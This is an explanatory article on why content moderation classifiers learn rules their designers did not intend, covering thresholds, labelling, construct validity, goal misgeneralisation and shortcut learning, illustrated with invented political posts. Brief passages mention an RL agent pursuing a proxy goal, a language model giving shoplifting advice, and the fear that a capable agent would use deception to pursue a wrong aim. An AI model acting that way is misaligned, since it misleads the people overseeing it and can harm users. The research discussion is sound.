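# Specification Gaps in Content Classifiers: What Moderation Models Learn and What Their Designers Meant

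## How a moderation classifier is built, and what makes political content ambiguous

Content moderation means deciding which posts an online service will carry, and in what form. Machines now make most of these decisions, according to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*. The Board is an independent body that reviews decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Much of this automation relies on classifiers, programs that sort items into categories such as "hate speech" and "not hate speech". To build a modern classifier, engineers collect examples that people have already sorted and use a training procedure to find a rule that reproduces the sorting, rather than writing the rule themselves.

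A classifier may learn a different rule from the one the company had in mind. This is a specification gap, a mismatch between what designers wanted a system to do and what it does. The gap can arise between the designers' intent and the rules and labels they build the system from, or between those rules and labels and the system's behavior. It is especially hard to diagnose in political speech. A classifier that removes a protest slogan may have learned the wrong cue, or it may be accurately reproducing a badly written rule or careless labels.

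### From a policy to a removal

In an invented example, somebody posts "Death to the dictator. He drank our river dry" under a news photograph of a president opening a dam.

The written policy comes first. Meta's *Violence and Incitement*, the standard on threats, forbids threats of violence that could lead to death. It also states that people call for violence "in non-serious and casual ways", and commits Meta to weighing language and context before treating such remarks as credible threats. The first passage supports classifying the dam post as a violation, and the second supports allowing it.

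Labellers work from a guide that is more detailed than the public policy, with definitions and borderline cases. The two texts can differ. The Oversight Board found that when a Pakistani news outlet reported a politician's violent figure of speech in May 2023, Meta's exception for raising awareness appeared only in its internal guidelines. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI wrote such a guide for its own moderation classifier. When instructions were vague, labellers relied on their own judgment and labelled inconsistently, so the model learned from conflicting examples. The team therefore held regular sessions on examples where outside labellers and in-house auditors disagreed, and rewrote the guide afterwards.

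A label records a person's judgment of whether an example violates policy and, if so, under which category. TSPA, a trade association for people who do this work, rates trained moderators as the most reliable labellers. Companies also use contractors, crowd workers and users' reports, though harassers have filed false reports to implicate innocent people. At Meta, reviewers mark which policy a post breaks, and Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* describes those marks as training data for its detection models. Meta also gives reviewers a tool that highlights slurs and the names of dangerous organisations. The tool presumably saves time, but it may also draw reviewers' attention to the same words a classifier could come to rely on.

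Violations are rare, which makes examples hard to find. Markov and colleagues found hateful threats in only 0.017% of the user prompts they sampled. They used the current model's scores to select many of the items for labelling, favouring high or uncertain scores. This yielded up to 22 times as many violating examples as random sampling, but the resulting training set over-represents content that the earlier model already scored as a possible violation.

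Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs agree with the labels. A feature is any property of the input that helps the classifier match the labels, such as a word, a tone or a colour in a picture. Nobody lists a neural network's features in advance. Engineers keep back some labelled examples, called held-out data, and test the finished classifier on them. A good result shows that the classifier reproduces the labels on posts like those in its training set, but not which features it used to do so. Markov and colleagues found that their model scored the bare phrase "all immigrants" as hate. They suspected the training data, in which 17 of the 21 examples containing the phrase had an undesired label.

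The finished classifier gives the dam post a score between 0 and 1, say 0.93, which engineers read as the classifier's confidence that the post violates policy. The platform acts on posts that score above a chosen threshold. TSPA gives the example of a system that removes everything above 0.99 and sends anything between 0.8 and 0.99 to a human reviewer. That system would send the dam post to a reviewer. If the platform lowered the removal threshold to 0.9, the system would remove the post without human review, even though the classifier had not changed.

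Platforms change their confidence thresholds. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) distinguishes the model that makes the prediction from the system that then deletes the post, demotes it (shows it to fewer people) or queues it for review. In 2023 Meta temporarily lowered its thresholds for content from Israel and Gaza, which the Oversight Board said removed a great deal of permitted speech about the conflict. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg promised the reverse, filters that "require much higher confidence" (quoted in Kayyali, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, 2025). A threshold change can therefore cause a sudden wave of wrongful removals even if what the classifier learned stays the same.

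The last stage is the appeal. In February 2024 Meta received more than seven million appeals against removals under its hate speech rules. Eight in ten people who appealed used a new option to explain the context. Of these, one in five said they had meant to raise awareness and one in three said they were joking. Meta receives the explanation only after the removal, and a person may never read it. In one case from Gaza, the Board reports, Meta based both the removal and the appeal decision on a classifier score. When a reviewer does decide, Meta's technology can learn from the decision, so a later classifier can repeat the reviewer's mistake.

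### Counting the errors

A false positive is a post that the classifier flags although the policy allows it. A false negative is a violating post that it lets through. Two ratios describe how often each happens:

- Precision = correct flags ÷ all flags
- Recall = correct flags ÷ all violating posts

Suppose that users publish 1,000,000 posts and 0.5% of them, or 5,000, break the rule. The classifier catches 90% of those, or 4,500, and misses 500. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 995,000 permitted posts, or 9,950. Of the 14,450 posts it flags, 4,500 break the rule, so its precision is about 31% and more than two-thirds of its flags are wrong.

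Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, does not show this. It is about 99% here, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99.5%. Kayyali warns that a platform can advertise a classifier as "99% accurate" and mean any of these measures.

Raising the threshold reduces wrongful flags but increases missed violations. The right-hand column below shows the results if, again for illustration, a higher threshold catches 60% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

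| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 4,500 | 3,000 |
| Wrong flags | 9,950 | 995 |
| Missed violations | 500 | 2,000 |
| Precision | 31% | 75% |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |

The classifier could produce all 9,950 wrong flags without relying on a badly chosen feature. When violations are this rare, even a small error rate on ordinary posts produces far more wrong flags than correct ones. The raw number of wrongful removals is therefore weak evidence about what a classifier has learned.

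The distribution of errors is more informative. Suppose 10,000 of the permitted posts are protest speech and the classifier wrongly flags 30% of them. Those 3,000 false positives are nearly a third of the total, though they come from only about 1% of the permitted posts. The overall rate can still be exactly 1%. Kayyali thinks it highly unlikely that real errors are spread evenly across users. A cluster like this would at least justify looking for a shortcut feature, which predicts the label in the training data without being part of what the label is about. It would not prove that one exists, since a clumsy policy or biased labels could produce the same cluster.

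### Three kinds of system

The trained classifier described so far receives a post and returns a score. It has to infer the safety policy from labelled examples because it "never actually sees" the policy, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) puts it. If the company changes its rule, engineers must retrain the classifier.

A policy-following model is a language model that receives the written policy along with the post and judges the post against the policy. OpenAI has released two such models, which also return their reasoning. A developer who wanted to protect protest speech could add a sentence saying that "death to" a ruler counts as a slogan unless the speaker names a time or a weapon, and the model would receive that sentence along with the next dam post. Labels still matter in training, since OpenAI trained the internal forerunner of these models by rewarding it for matching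 the judgments of human experts.

OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform the new models, and that the new models are slow and need a lot of computation. In some launches, reasoning about safety took as much as 16% of all the computing power. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore runs small classifiers first and sends only the posts they select to the larger model, so the larger model never checks the rest against the written policy.

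A matching bank stores items that reviewers have already judged and compares new uploads with them, rather than classifying new content. It is very good at finding copies of the same picture, so a reviewer's mistake spreads to every copy. When a reviewer mistakenly banked a cartoon about police violence in Colombia, Meta removed identical posts, and the Oversight Board later took up the case. Near-copies cause a different problem. Meta gives the example of a misleading image, a screenshot of that image, and a third version in which two changed words make the headline true. Matching that is loose enough to catch the screenshot also removes the true version.

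Large platforms combine these methods, and the mix is changing. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announces a phased move to more advanced models that Meta says understand more context, slang and regional code words. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) confirms that deployment has begun. Meta gives figures for improvements on scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, but not on political speech.

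### Where the words do not settle the matter

Political content is ambiguous when its words could be either a rule violation or legitimate political expression, depending on the context. Whether a classifier can judge such a post correctly depends a good deal on where that context is found.

Sometimes the post itself contains the context needed to classify it, as in "A man on the bus called my mother vermin. Nobody said a word." The post quotes hatred in order to oppose it, and a text classifier receives the report, the quotation and the reproach, which is all the information it needs. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* allows such quotation where the speaker's intention is clear, and OpenAI's 2022 labelling guide had a separate non-violating category for it. But, as TSPA explains, text about hate speech shares much of its vocabulary with hate speech. Removing such a post is more suspicious than most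 removals, because missing information can't explain it.

News reports about banned groups are harder to judge from the text alone. "The group's spokesman said its fighters now hold the airport" could come from a newspaper or from the group's own channel. Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* policy forbids glorifying such groups but allows users to report on them, discuss them neutrally or condemn them. The caption helps, and a classifier usually has it. Knowing who runs the account helps more, but whether a classifier receives that information depends on its design. According to the Oversight Board, Meta's systems once missed violent speech against transgender people from a user whose profile openly declared transphobia. Meta's newer impersonation models, however, do analyse profile details and posting patterns.

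A satirical post can contain offending words without showing whom it mocks. A mock election poster might read, "Vote Clean Streets! Foreigners are rats, and we have never met one." Meta allows this only if the post mocks the hateful element or attributes it to someone else in order to mock them. A voter who has seen the real party's posters understands the joke immediately. A classifier normally receives the parody without the campaign it parodies, although a large language model may know something about the party from its training.

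Whether a reclaimed slur is an insult depends on who says it and to whom. In Ecuador, "cholo" has been used to insult indigenous and mestizo people, but friends also use it for each other. One of the removals that the Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) overturned involved "my cholo" used as an affectionate greeting. Interpreting the word correctly requires knowing the speaker's background, the friendship and the local usage. A classifier can learn local usage from well-chosen training data, but a short comment rarely shows the speaker's background or the friendship. Because Meta's policy permits removal when the intention is unclear, someone who writes a short comment to a friend using the word risks having it removed.

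The meaning of some slogans depends on events. "We are all antifa. See you Saturday" may announce a peaceful march against fascism or a street fight, and a reader can tell which only by knowing what is planned for Saturday and by whom. A classifier normally has just the sentence and perhaps a picture. Moderation rules can also name specific words. The Intercept's *Facebook and Instagram Tighten Censorship Rules for Saying “Antifa”* (2026) reports that Meta now restricts posts that combine "antifa" with "content-level threat signals". A classifier that reacts strongly to the word after such a change may be doing what its designers asked. Single words can be ambiguous too. Meta told the Oversight Board that it moderated "shaheed", an Arabic term with multiple meanings, more than any other word.

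The remaining case is the dam post, which rhetorically wishes death on a ruler. The closest real example is the Persian slogan "marg bar Khamenei", which literally calls for the death of Ayatollah Khamenei but which the Oversight Board's *Iran protest slogan* (2024) reads as "down with" him. Whether such a post is a threat depends largely on idiom, which translation can distort. In the Oversight Board's *Rhetorical Threats Against Authorities* (2026), Meta first translated an Urdu curse on corrupt officials as a prayer that God "drown" them, then corrected this to "damn". The rest depends on the danger to the target and on whether anyone is likely to act. For veiled threats, Meta's policy expressly requires further context before enforcement, such as local expertise that violence could be imminent, or a report from the target. A classifier that receives only the dam post has none of this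 context, and neither did the labeller if they saw only the post.

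## Taxonomies of specification failure applied to classifiers

Wrongful removals have different causes, which need different fixes. AI safety researchers have a vocabulary for classifying these causes, but they developed much of it for robots and game-playing agents, so it needs some adjustment to fit moderation classifiers.

### Wishes, blueprint and behaviour

Vika's *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (2018) lists specification as one of three areas of technical safety, alongside robustness and assurance. The blog's first post, written by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini in 2018, draws the basic distinction between the ideal specification (what the designers want), the design specification (what they actually use to build the system) and the revealed specification (the description that best fits what the system then does). *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) pairs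 these three with the words wishes, blueprint and behaviour.

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explain the distinction to policymakers using the example of a robot that moves a mug. Ideally, the robot moves the mug in reasonable time and breaks nothing. The designers can't program that ideal directly, so they write a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. The robot's actual behaviour is the revealed specification, which Rudner and Toner say typically differs from both the ideal and the formula.

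Rudner and Toner also give an example closer to moderation. Amazon built a tool that rated job applicants' résumés from one to five stars, and trained it on the résumés of people the company had already hired. The tool learned to mark down résumés containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Rudner and Toner place the fault between the ideal and design specifications, because Amazon wanted strong candidates but specified candidates who resembled earlier hires. The word "women's" is still a shortcut feature, but a better training procedure would only have reproduced the old hiring decisions more closely. A moderation classifier trained on years of hasty removals has the same problem, and its engineers could spend a long time improving the model before anyone examined the removals.

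*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) applied the distinction to language systems. The paper is about systems that produce text, whereas a classifier only returns a score, but it uses "specification" broadly enough to cover the data and training procedure of other learning systems. In its account, the data may be wrong, in the inputs or in the labels, often because designers use a dataset that they did not collect and lack the resources to audit. The training process may be wrong regardless of the data. One of the paper's examples is a question-answering system whose answers change the world it has to describe. Designers may also fail to specify what should happen under distributional shift, when the system encounters content unlike its training data.

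Researchers do not agree on how to classify failures under distributional shift. Kenton and colleagues treat them as misspecification, a gap between the ideal and design specifications. Shah and colleagues place some of them between the design and revealed specifications, provided that the feedback in training was correct. Suppose a classifier was trained without any satirical election posters and removes the first one it receives. In Kenton's account the designers left something out, while in Shah's they may have given correct feedback throughout and training still produced the wrong rule. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it affects who appears to be at fault.

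### Does the label measure what it claims to measure?

Social scientists treat the gap between ideal and design as a question of construct validity. They often want to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as socioeconomic status, so they infer them from things they can observe, such as income. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, call the thing of interest the construct and the method of inferring it the operationalisation. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting measurements are meaningful and useful as measures of the construct.

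Their clearest example is the models American health systems use to pick out the patients who would gain most from extra care. The designers reasoned that the neediest patients would gain most, and used the cost of care as a measure of need. But Black patients had less access to care, so their care had cost less than that of other patients with the same level of need, and predicting cost more accurately would not have helped. In one model that Obermeyer and colleagues examined, only 18% of the selected patients were Black.

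"Praise of a terrorist group" is a construct in this sense. It depends on the speaker's attitude, which labellers cannot see and have to infer from the words. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of construct validity, all of them matters of degree. These are the most useful for moderation labels:

- **Content validity:** whether the label covers the whole construct and nothing else. A "praise" label that misses songs of praise has a problem here, and so does one that covers every mention of the group.
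- **Discriminant validity:** whether the label also tracks something that it shouldn't. If labellers find "praise" more often in Arabic posts than in faithful translations of the same posts, the label is partly measuring language.
- **Convergent validity:** whether the label agrees with an established measurement of the same thing, such as careful decisions by the platform's policy staff.
- **Consequential validity:** what happens when somebody acts on the label, and whether the platform can accept it.

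The remaining aspects are face validity (whether the measurements look plausible), predictive validity (whether they predict related facts that were not used to produce them) and hypothesis validity (whether they support substantive hypotheses about the construct). Accuracy on held-out data establishes none of the seven, because the held-out labels come from the same procedure as the training labels.

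Agreement between two measurements doesn't show that either is valid if they share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach note that two crime-risk models that both count arrests will probably agree with each other, although arrests are a poor record of crime. Something similar happened with Perspective, a free service that scores comments for toxicity. Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, launched it in 2017 and will close it at the end of 2026. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the labelling scheme accepted comments that met either half of this definition. A rude attack on a minister that keeps people arguing would therefore be labelled toxic without meeting the definition. Researchers who tested Perspective on toxicity benchmarks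 mostly used labels derived from the same scheme. Hartmann and colleagues point out that a good result on these benchmarks confirms that the model follows the scheme, but not that the scheme captures toxicity.

Perspective also did badly on reliability, which Jacobs and Wallach treat separately from validity. A reliable measure gives the same input the same score later if the construct hasn't changed. Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. The revealed specification had changed without any change to the public definition.

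Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, suggest how such gaps arise. They distinguish between a loose background concept, a systematised concept that states exactly what the measurer means, the measurement instrument, and the measurements it yields. They say people in machine learning tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. On a platform, the written policy ought to supply the systematised concept.

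### Goal misgeneralisation in a system without goals

A system can also fail even when its feedback is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, a program that learns by trial and reward, to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The reward had been correct throughout training, but running right had earned it as reliably as looking for the coin would have. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

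This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but its behaviour fits a different goal from the one that training rewarded. The researchers would have called it a failure of capability if the agent had got stuck behind a crate.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) analyses goal misgeneralisation in terms of goals that a system represents internally, and a small text classifier used for moderation would hardly qualify. Shah and colleagues use a looser definition. They ask whether the system's behaviour amounts to doing some other task well, and they expressly do not require an internal goal or desire, which lets them include image classifiers. One such classifier was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. In another's training data, wolves appeared only in snowy pictures, so it in effect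 learned to detect snow.

Their definition also requires the system to be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They provisionally say a system has a capability if a little extra tuning would bring it out. This suggests an experiment for moderation. If a classifier flags news reports that name a banned group, engineers could briefly retrain it on a few correctly labelled reports. If it then separates reporting from praise, it already had the capability but had learned the wrong rule. If it still can't, it may be unable to tell the two apart, and the remedy might be a larger model or more context about the speaker.

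Langosco and colleagues are more cautious. They think it is difficult to separate failures of capability from failures of goal in supervised learning, where a model trains on labelled examples. In a game, how the world works is separate from what earns a reward, so one can assess an agent's skill and aim separately, but a classifier's training has no such division. Much of the interest in goal misgeneralisation also comes from the fear that a very capable agent would use its skills, including deception, to pursue the wrong aim, whereas a classifier that reacts to a group's name does harm by misjudging individual posts.

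So the term can describe a pattern in a classifier's errors. It fits when the labels were correct, more than one rule reproduced them, and the classifier's mistakes consistently follow the wrong rule. For most purposes, "the classifier learned the wrong rule" is plainer. The longer term is still a useful reminder to check the labels first, because it applies only if they were correct.

### One news report and five places for a gap

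In an invented example, a platform forbids praise of terrorist groups, and a news agency posts, "The Northern Front said on Tuesday that its fighters had taken the airport." The platform's staff want reports like this to stay up, but the system removes the post.

The error may have arisen when the staff's intent was turned into policy. They wanted to stop celebration and recruitment, but the drafter wrote "praise, support or amplification", and a report of a military success arguably amplifies it. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) describes platform policies as instruments of enforcement, full of thresholds, exceptions and institutional trade-offs. A drafter who forgets one exception creates a gap before anyone labels any content. To find it, the company can give the rule and the report to several careful readers who know nothing else about what it wants. If they conclude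 that the rule requires removing the report, and the staff didn't want that, the policy is at fault.

Alternatively, the policy protects news reporting, but labellers mark it as a violation. A labeller with a long queue sees the group's name and marks a violation, or everyone follows a labelling guide that treats a repeated claim of victory as praise. Perspective's labelling scheme has this gap between policy and labels. Policy staff can look for it by slowly relabelling a random sample against the written rule and counting the differences, though they must allow for cases where competent labellers disagree.

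A training set can mislead a classifier even if every label is correct. If engineers gathered their examples mostly from the Northern Front's own channels, the group's name will appear almost entirely in propaganda. Live content also changes. Shah and colleagues warn that learned behaviour can depend on features that never varied in training, and imagine a scheduling assistant, trained before the pandemic, that goes on booking restaurants during it. If the Northern Front captures the capital, having never governed before, reports on the city's water supply will start to name it. Engineers can detect this gap by taking the posts that name the group and comparing the share that are news in live content with the share in the training data.

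A classifier may also rely on the name when the training set contains plenty of correctly labelled news reports, because several rules fit the examples about equally well. A substitution test can reveal this by replacing "Northern Front" with the name of a regular army and measuring how far the score moves. In measurement terms, this is a test of discriminant validity, but on its own it shows only that the name affects the score. The score would move just as far if labellers had marked every mention of the group as praise and the classifier had learned exactly that. Evaluators therefore need to check the labels and the sample before they attribute the result to the learned rule.

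That leaves the step from score to action. Perhaps the classifier returns a modest 0.62, and the platform, which normally removes posts at 0.90, has lowered its threshold to 0.60 for the duration of the war. The logs would settle that quickly. A subtler error concerns what a score means. Jigsaw scaled Perspective's scores on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, as Hartmann and colleagues report. Suppose that on such a dataset a score of 0.9 really did mean nine chances in ten. On a platform where only 0.5% of posts break the rule, and where violating and permitted posts otherwise look as they did in the dataset, the odds become

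9 × (0.005 ÷ 0.995) ≈ 0.045 to 1,

or a chance of about 4%. An engineer who reads 0.9 as "ninety per cent certain" will remove far more innocent posts than expected.

The three specifications are too coarse to distinguish these places. The design specification includes the policy, the labels and the training sample, which different people produce at different times. The scheme also has no separate name for a badly chosen threshold.

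| Place | Example | Name in the taxonomies | Observation that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to policy | The rule forbids "amplification" and makes no exception for news | Gap between ideal and design specification | Careful readers agree that the report breaks the rule, and the staff who wanted the rule reject that result |
| Policy to labels | Labellers mark every mention of the group as praise | Misspecified labels; low content validity | Policy staff relabel a random sample against the written rule and reach different verdicts |
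| Labelled sample to live content | The group's name appears in the training set almost only in propaganda | Misspecified data, or distributional shift | News makes up a much larger share of live posts naming the group than of training posts naming it |
| Labels to learned rule | The training set has many correctly labelled reports, but the classifier scores by name | Gap between design and revealed specification; goal misgeneralisation | The score moves sharply in a substitution test, and checks have already cleared the labels and the sample |
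| Score to action | The platform lowers its threshold from 0.90 to 0.60 and removes a report that scores 0.62 | No separate name among the three specifications; a matter of consequential validity | The report's score has not changed, and the old threshold would have left it up |

### Can anyone tell the places apart?

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) accepts that a flawed specification and a flawed generalisation from it can occur in the same system, and even specialists can fail to tell which one caused a particular failure. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice to someone who asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues speculated that its training had included few harmful questions, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended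 rule did. But OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the shoplifting advice. One of the model's creators guessed that labellers had been inconsistent on such questions, and Shah and colleagues did not settle which explanation was right.

Causes can also combine. Suppose careless labels raised the news report's score from 0.40 to 0.62, and the wartime measure lowered the removal threshold from 0.90 to 0.60. The report is removed, but correcting the labels alone would have kept it up, because 0.40 is below 0.60, and so would restoring the threshold alone, because 0.62 is below 0.90. Neither can be singled out as the real cause, because the removal required both.

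This damages the scheme less than it seems to, because each place corresponds to something the company can change while holding the rest fixed. It can redraft the rule, relabel the same posts, add new posts, retrain on the same posts by another method, or move the threshold. In the example just given, two such changes fully explain the removal, although neither is the only cause. CoinRun can be read the same way. One could blame the narrow set of training levels or the rule the agent learned from them, but the experiment with 2% of levels showed that changing the levels was enough to fix most of the fault.

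The objection applies more strongly to outsiders, who can't run most of these experiments. Hartmann and colleagues say that researchers could measure Perspective's biases but could not attribute them to a source, because Jigsaw had disclosed too little about its data and labelling. Someone who sees only a platform's removals is in at least as weak a position, and may be able to conclude only that there is a gap somewhere between the policy and the removal.

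### Rules without a settled intent

A deeper objection is that an ideal specification requires somebody to have an ideal. Kenton and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the target might be what one person, a company, a country or all of humanity wants. Even for a single party, it might be their instructions, stated intentions, interests or the preferences their choices reveal.

A platform may have several incompatible goals for political speech. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) describes platforms as balancing seemingly contradictory objectives, since removing toxic posts also distorts the remaining discussion. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) lists competing policy interests and rapidly changing policies among the reasons even expert raters vary in accuracy.

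If the agency's one-line report were instead a long interview in which the Northern Front's spokesman explained the group's aims and the journalist barely interrupted, the counter-terrorism team would want it removed, but the staff who deal with publishers would want it left up. The chief executive has never thought about the question and might answer it differently before and after an election. If the classifier flags the interview, there may be no fact about whether that decision departs from the company's intent.

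Jacobs and Wallach ask only that anyone measuring a contested construct state which understanding of it they are using. Some traditions of measurement require everyone to agree on a single understanding before anyone can claim content validity, which Jacobs and Wallach find impractical because people often need to measure things they disagree about. Their example is COMPAS, a program used in the American justice system to score defendants' risk of reoffending. Its critics found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Its vendor answered that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. When the groups' reoffending rates differ, no such system can satisfy both standards. The two sides disagreed about what fairness is, and Jacobs and Wallach complain that the mathematics concealed this from the people most affected.

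For the interview, the reply means that the platform may adopt either rule but has to write down which. The written rule then becomes the fixed standard for the other four gaps, whatever anyone at the company privately hoped for. This protects a good deal of political speech, because people probably disagree less than the objection suggests. Few people at any platform would want to delete the one-line report about the airport or keep "Glory to the Front, may it burn the next town too".

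The objection still holds where the company has not chosen a rule. Labellers then decide case by case, and the classifier learns a blend of their decisions, which becomes the platform's rule although nobody adopted it. Because the company never made a rule, the classifier cannot have failed to learn it, and better training cannot supply one. A critic can still demand consistency. A platform that removes an interview with one banned group's spokesman and keeps a matching interview with another's owes its users an explanation, whichever rule it eventually picks. But people can disagree about whether two interviews match, and Jacobs and Wallach classify similarity itself as a contested construct.

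## Why training can settle on an unintended feature

A classifier may learn to react to an unintended feature even when the platform's rule is clear, its labellers apply the rule carefully, and there is no bug. Training measures how closely the classifier's scores match the labels on one collection of examples, and an unintended feature can improve that match.

### How a slogan becomes evidence

Classifiers usually learn by reducing a quantity called log loss. For each training comment, the classifier gives a probability that the comment violates the policy, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. If the comment is a violation, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. The training procedure calculates which small changes to the classifier's internal numbers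 would lower the average loss, makes them, and repeats this many times.

In an invented example, a platform that forbids threats trains a classifier during a dispute over a dam. Protesters use the slogan "The river is ours", and so do some people who threaten the engineers. The platform has 10,000 labelled comments:

| | Violating | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the slogan | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
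| Without the slogan | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |

A program that flagged nothing would be right on the 8,850 permitted comments, which are 88.5% of all comments. The rule "flag the slogan" would be right on 92.5% of all comments: the 700 violating comments that contain the slogan and the 8,550 permitted comments that don't.

Log loss gives the same ranking. If the classifier can't tell comments apart at all, its best score for every comment is the overall rate of violations, 0.115, and the average loss is 0.357. Now suppose it can detect the slogan and nothing else. For the comments with the slogan, the average cost of a score p is

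−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.7. The best score for the other comments is 0.05 by the same reasoning. With these two scores the average loss over all 10,000 comments falls to 0.240, about a third lower than before.

Then a large protest begins and the slogan appears in 20,000 posts, of which 5% are threats. The rule flags all of them, and 19,000 of those flags are wrong. Testing on held-out data would not have revealed the problem to the engineers, because those comments came from the same source as the training set, and the rule is right on about 92.5% of them too.

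A cautious platform might not remove a comment that scores only 0.70, but the slogan can still lead to removal when combined with other features. A comment with the slogan has odds of 7 to 3 of being a violation, about 44 times the odds of 5 to 95 for a comment without it. Suppose that angry wording multiplies the odds by four, whether or not the slogan is there. An angry comment then scores 0.17 without the slogan and 0.90 with it, which is enough for automatic removal at a threshold of 0.90.

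A real classifier receives the whole comment, so it can also learn what threats look like. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the target of this kind of training as the probability of the label given the entire input. If the rest of the wording always determined whether a comment was a threat, the slogan would add no information and the ideal predictor would not use it.

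The wording of a comment often doesn't settle whether it is a threat. Suppose that 200 training comments say something like "See you at the site office on Friday", and that half of them also contain a particular slogan. Labellers who could read the surrounding thread judged 60 of the 100 comments with the slogan to be threats, but only 10 of the 100 without it. A classifier that receives only the comment should score the two groups 0.60 and 0.10, and the slogan accounts for the whole difference. Log loss doesn't measure whether a feature is part of what the designers meant by a threat, so using any feature will lower the loss if it adds information about the label beyond what the classifier's other detectable features provide.

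*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) uses the term "structural failure" for cases where a predictor that ignored the unwanted feature would do worse on held-out data. It cites a skin cancer model that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the photographs didn't show, so the best predictor on those photographs had to use the ink. The ink would be no help in a clinic that ran the model before a doctor had marked anything. A moderation classifier that received the number of user complaints about a post would have a similar weakness, especially once harassers started filing false complaints.

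### What makes a feature a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, such as real use. The slogan rule fits this definition once the protest starts. It is less clear whether to call the rule a shortcut if the protest never happens and the classifier stays right 92.5% of the time.

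*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a later attempt to unify the field's terms, defines shortcuts by relevance instead. If a feature is irrelevant to the task as its designers intend it, any correlation between that feature and the label is spurious, however strong. The correlation becomes a shortcut when a model bases its decisions on it. By this definition, the slogan rule is a shortcut even in a quiet year, provided the platform considers the slogan irrelevant to whether somebody made a threat.

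Under this definition, nobody can identify a shortcut from the data alone. The survey's running example is a model that sorts pictures of birds into waterbirds and landbirds but relies on the background. If the task were to classify habitats, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird would be the spurious one. Likewise, the platform's rule determines whether "The river is ours" is a shortcut.

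The survey also distinguishes two sources of spurious correlations. Some exist in the world, as when waterbirds spend more time near water. Others are accidents of data collection, as when a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures. The slogan's correlation with threats could be of either kind. People who post it may be more likely to make threats, or the engineers may have gathered most of their examples from a few violent channels.

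More careful collection removes the correlation only if the way the data was collected created it. If the correlation exists in the world, even a perfectly random sample will contain it, and using it will improve the classifier's average accuracy for as long as the pattern lasts. Using it is still open to objection, because a policy against threats concerns what a person has said, and this classifier removes a peaceful protester's post because of what other people have written next to the same four words.

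### Why an easy feature can win when it is redundant

The slogan can keep its influence even once the classifier has a reliable way of recognising threats. Puli and colleagues built a small artificial task to show this.

Puli and colleagues trained a linear model, which multiplies each input by a learned weight and adds the results, on 1,000 examples. Each example has a label of +1 or −1 and 300 numbers as its input. One of these numbers always equals the label, so a model that used it alone would never be wrong. Another, the shortcut, is ten times as large as the first and has the same sign as the label in 90% of the training examples. The other 298 are random noise. The model classified every training example correctly. On 1,000 new examples in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, it was right less than 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

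Log loss keeps falling as examples move further onto the correct side of the boundary, so training continues even after the model classifies every example correctly. It moves towards the solution that keeps every example at an adequate distance from the boundary with the smallest possible weights. Because the shortcut is ten times as large as the reliable number, a weight of 0.1 on it changes the score as much as a weight of 1 on the reliable number. The model can therefore use a small weight on the shortcut to handle the 900 or so examples where it indicates the correct label. The model gets the other 100 right by fitting the random noise in each of them, which amounts to memorising them and doesn't help with new examples.

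After 50,000 passes through the data, the training loss was around a billionth but the test accuracy was still below 50%, so the low accuracy was not simply a result of stopping training too early.

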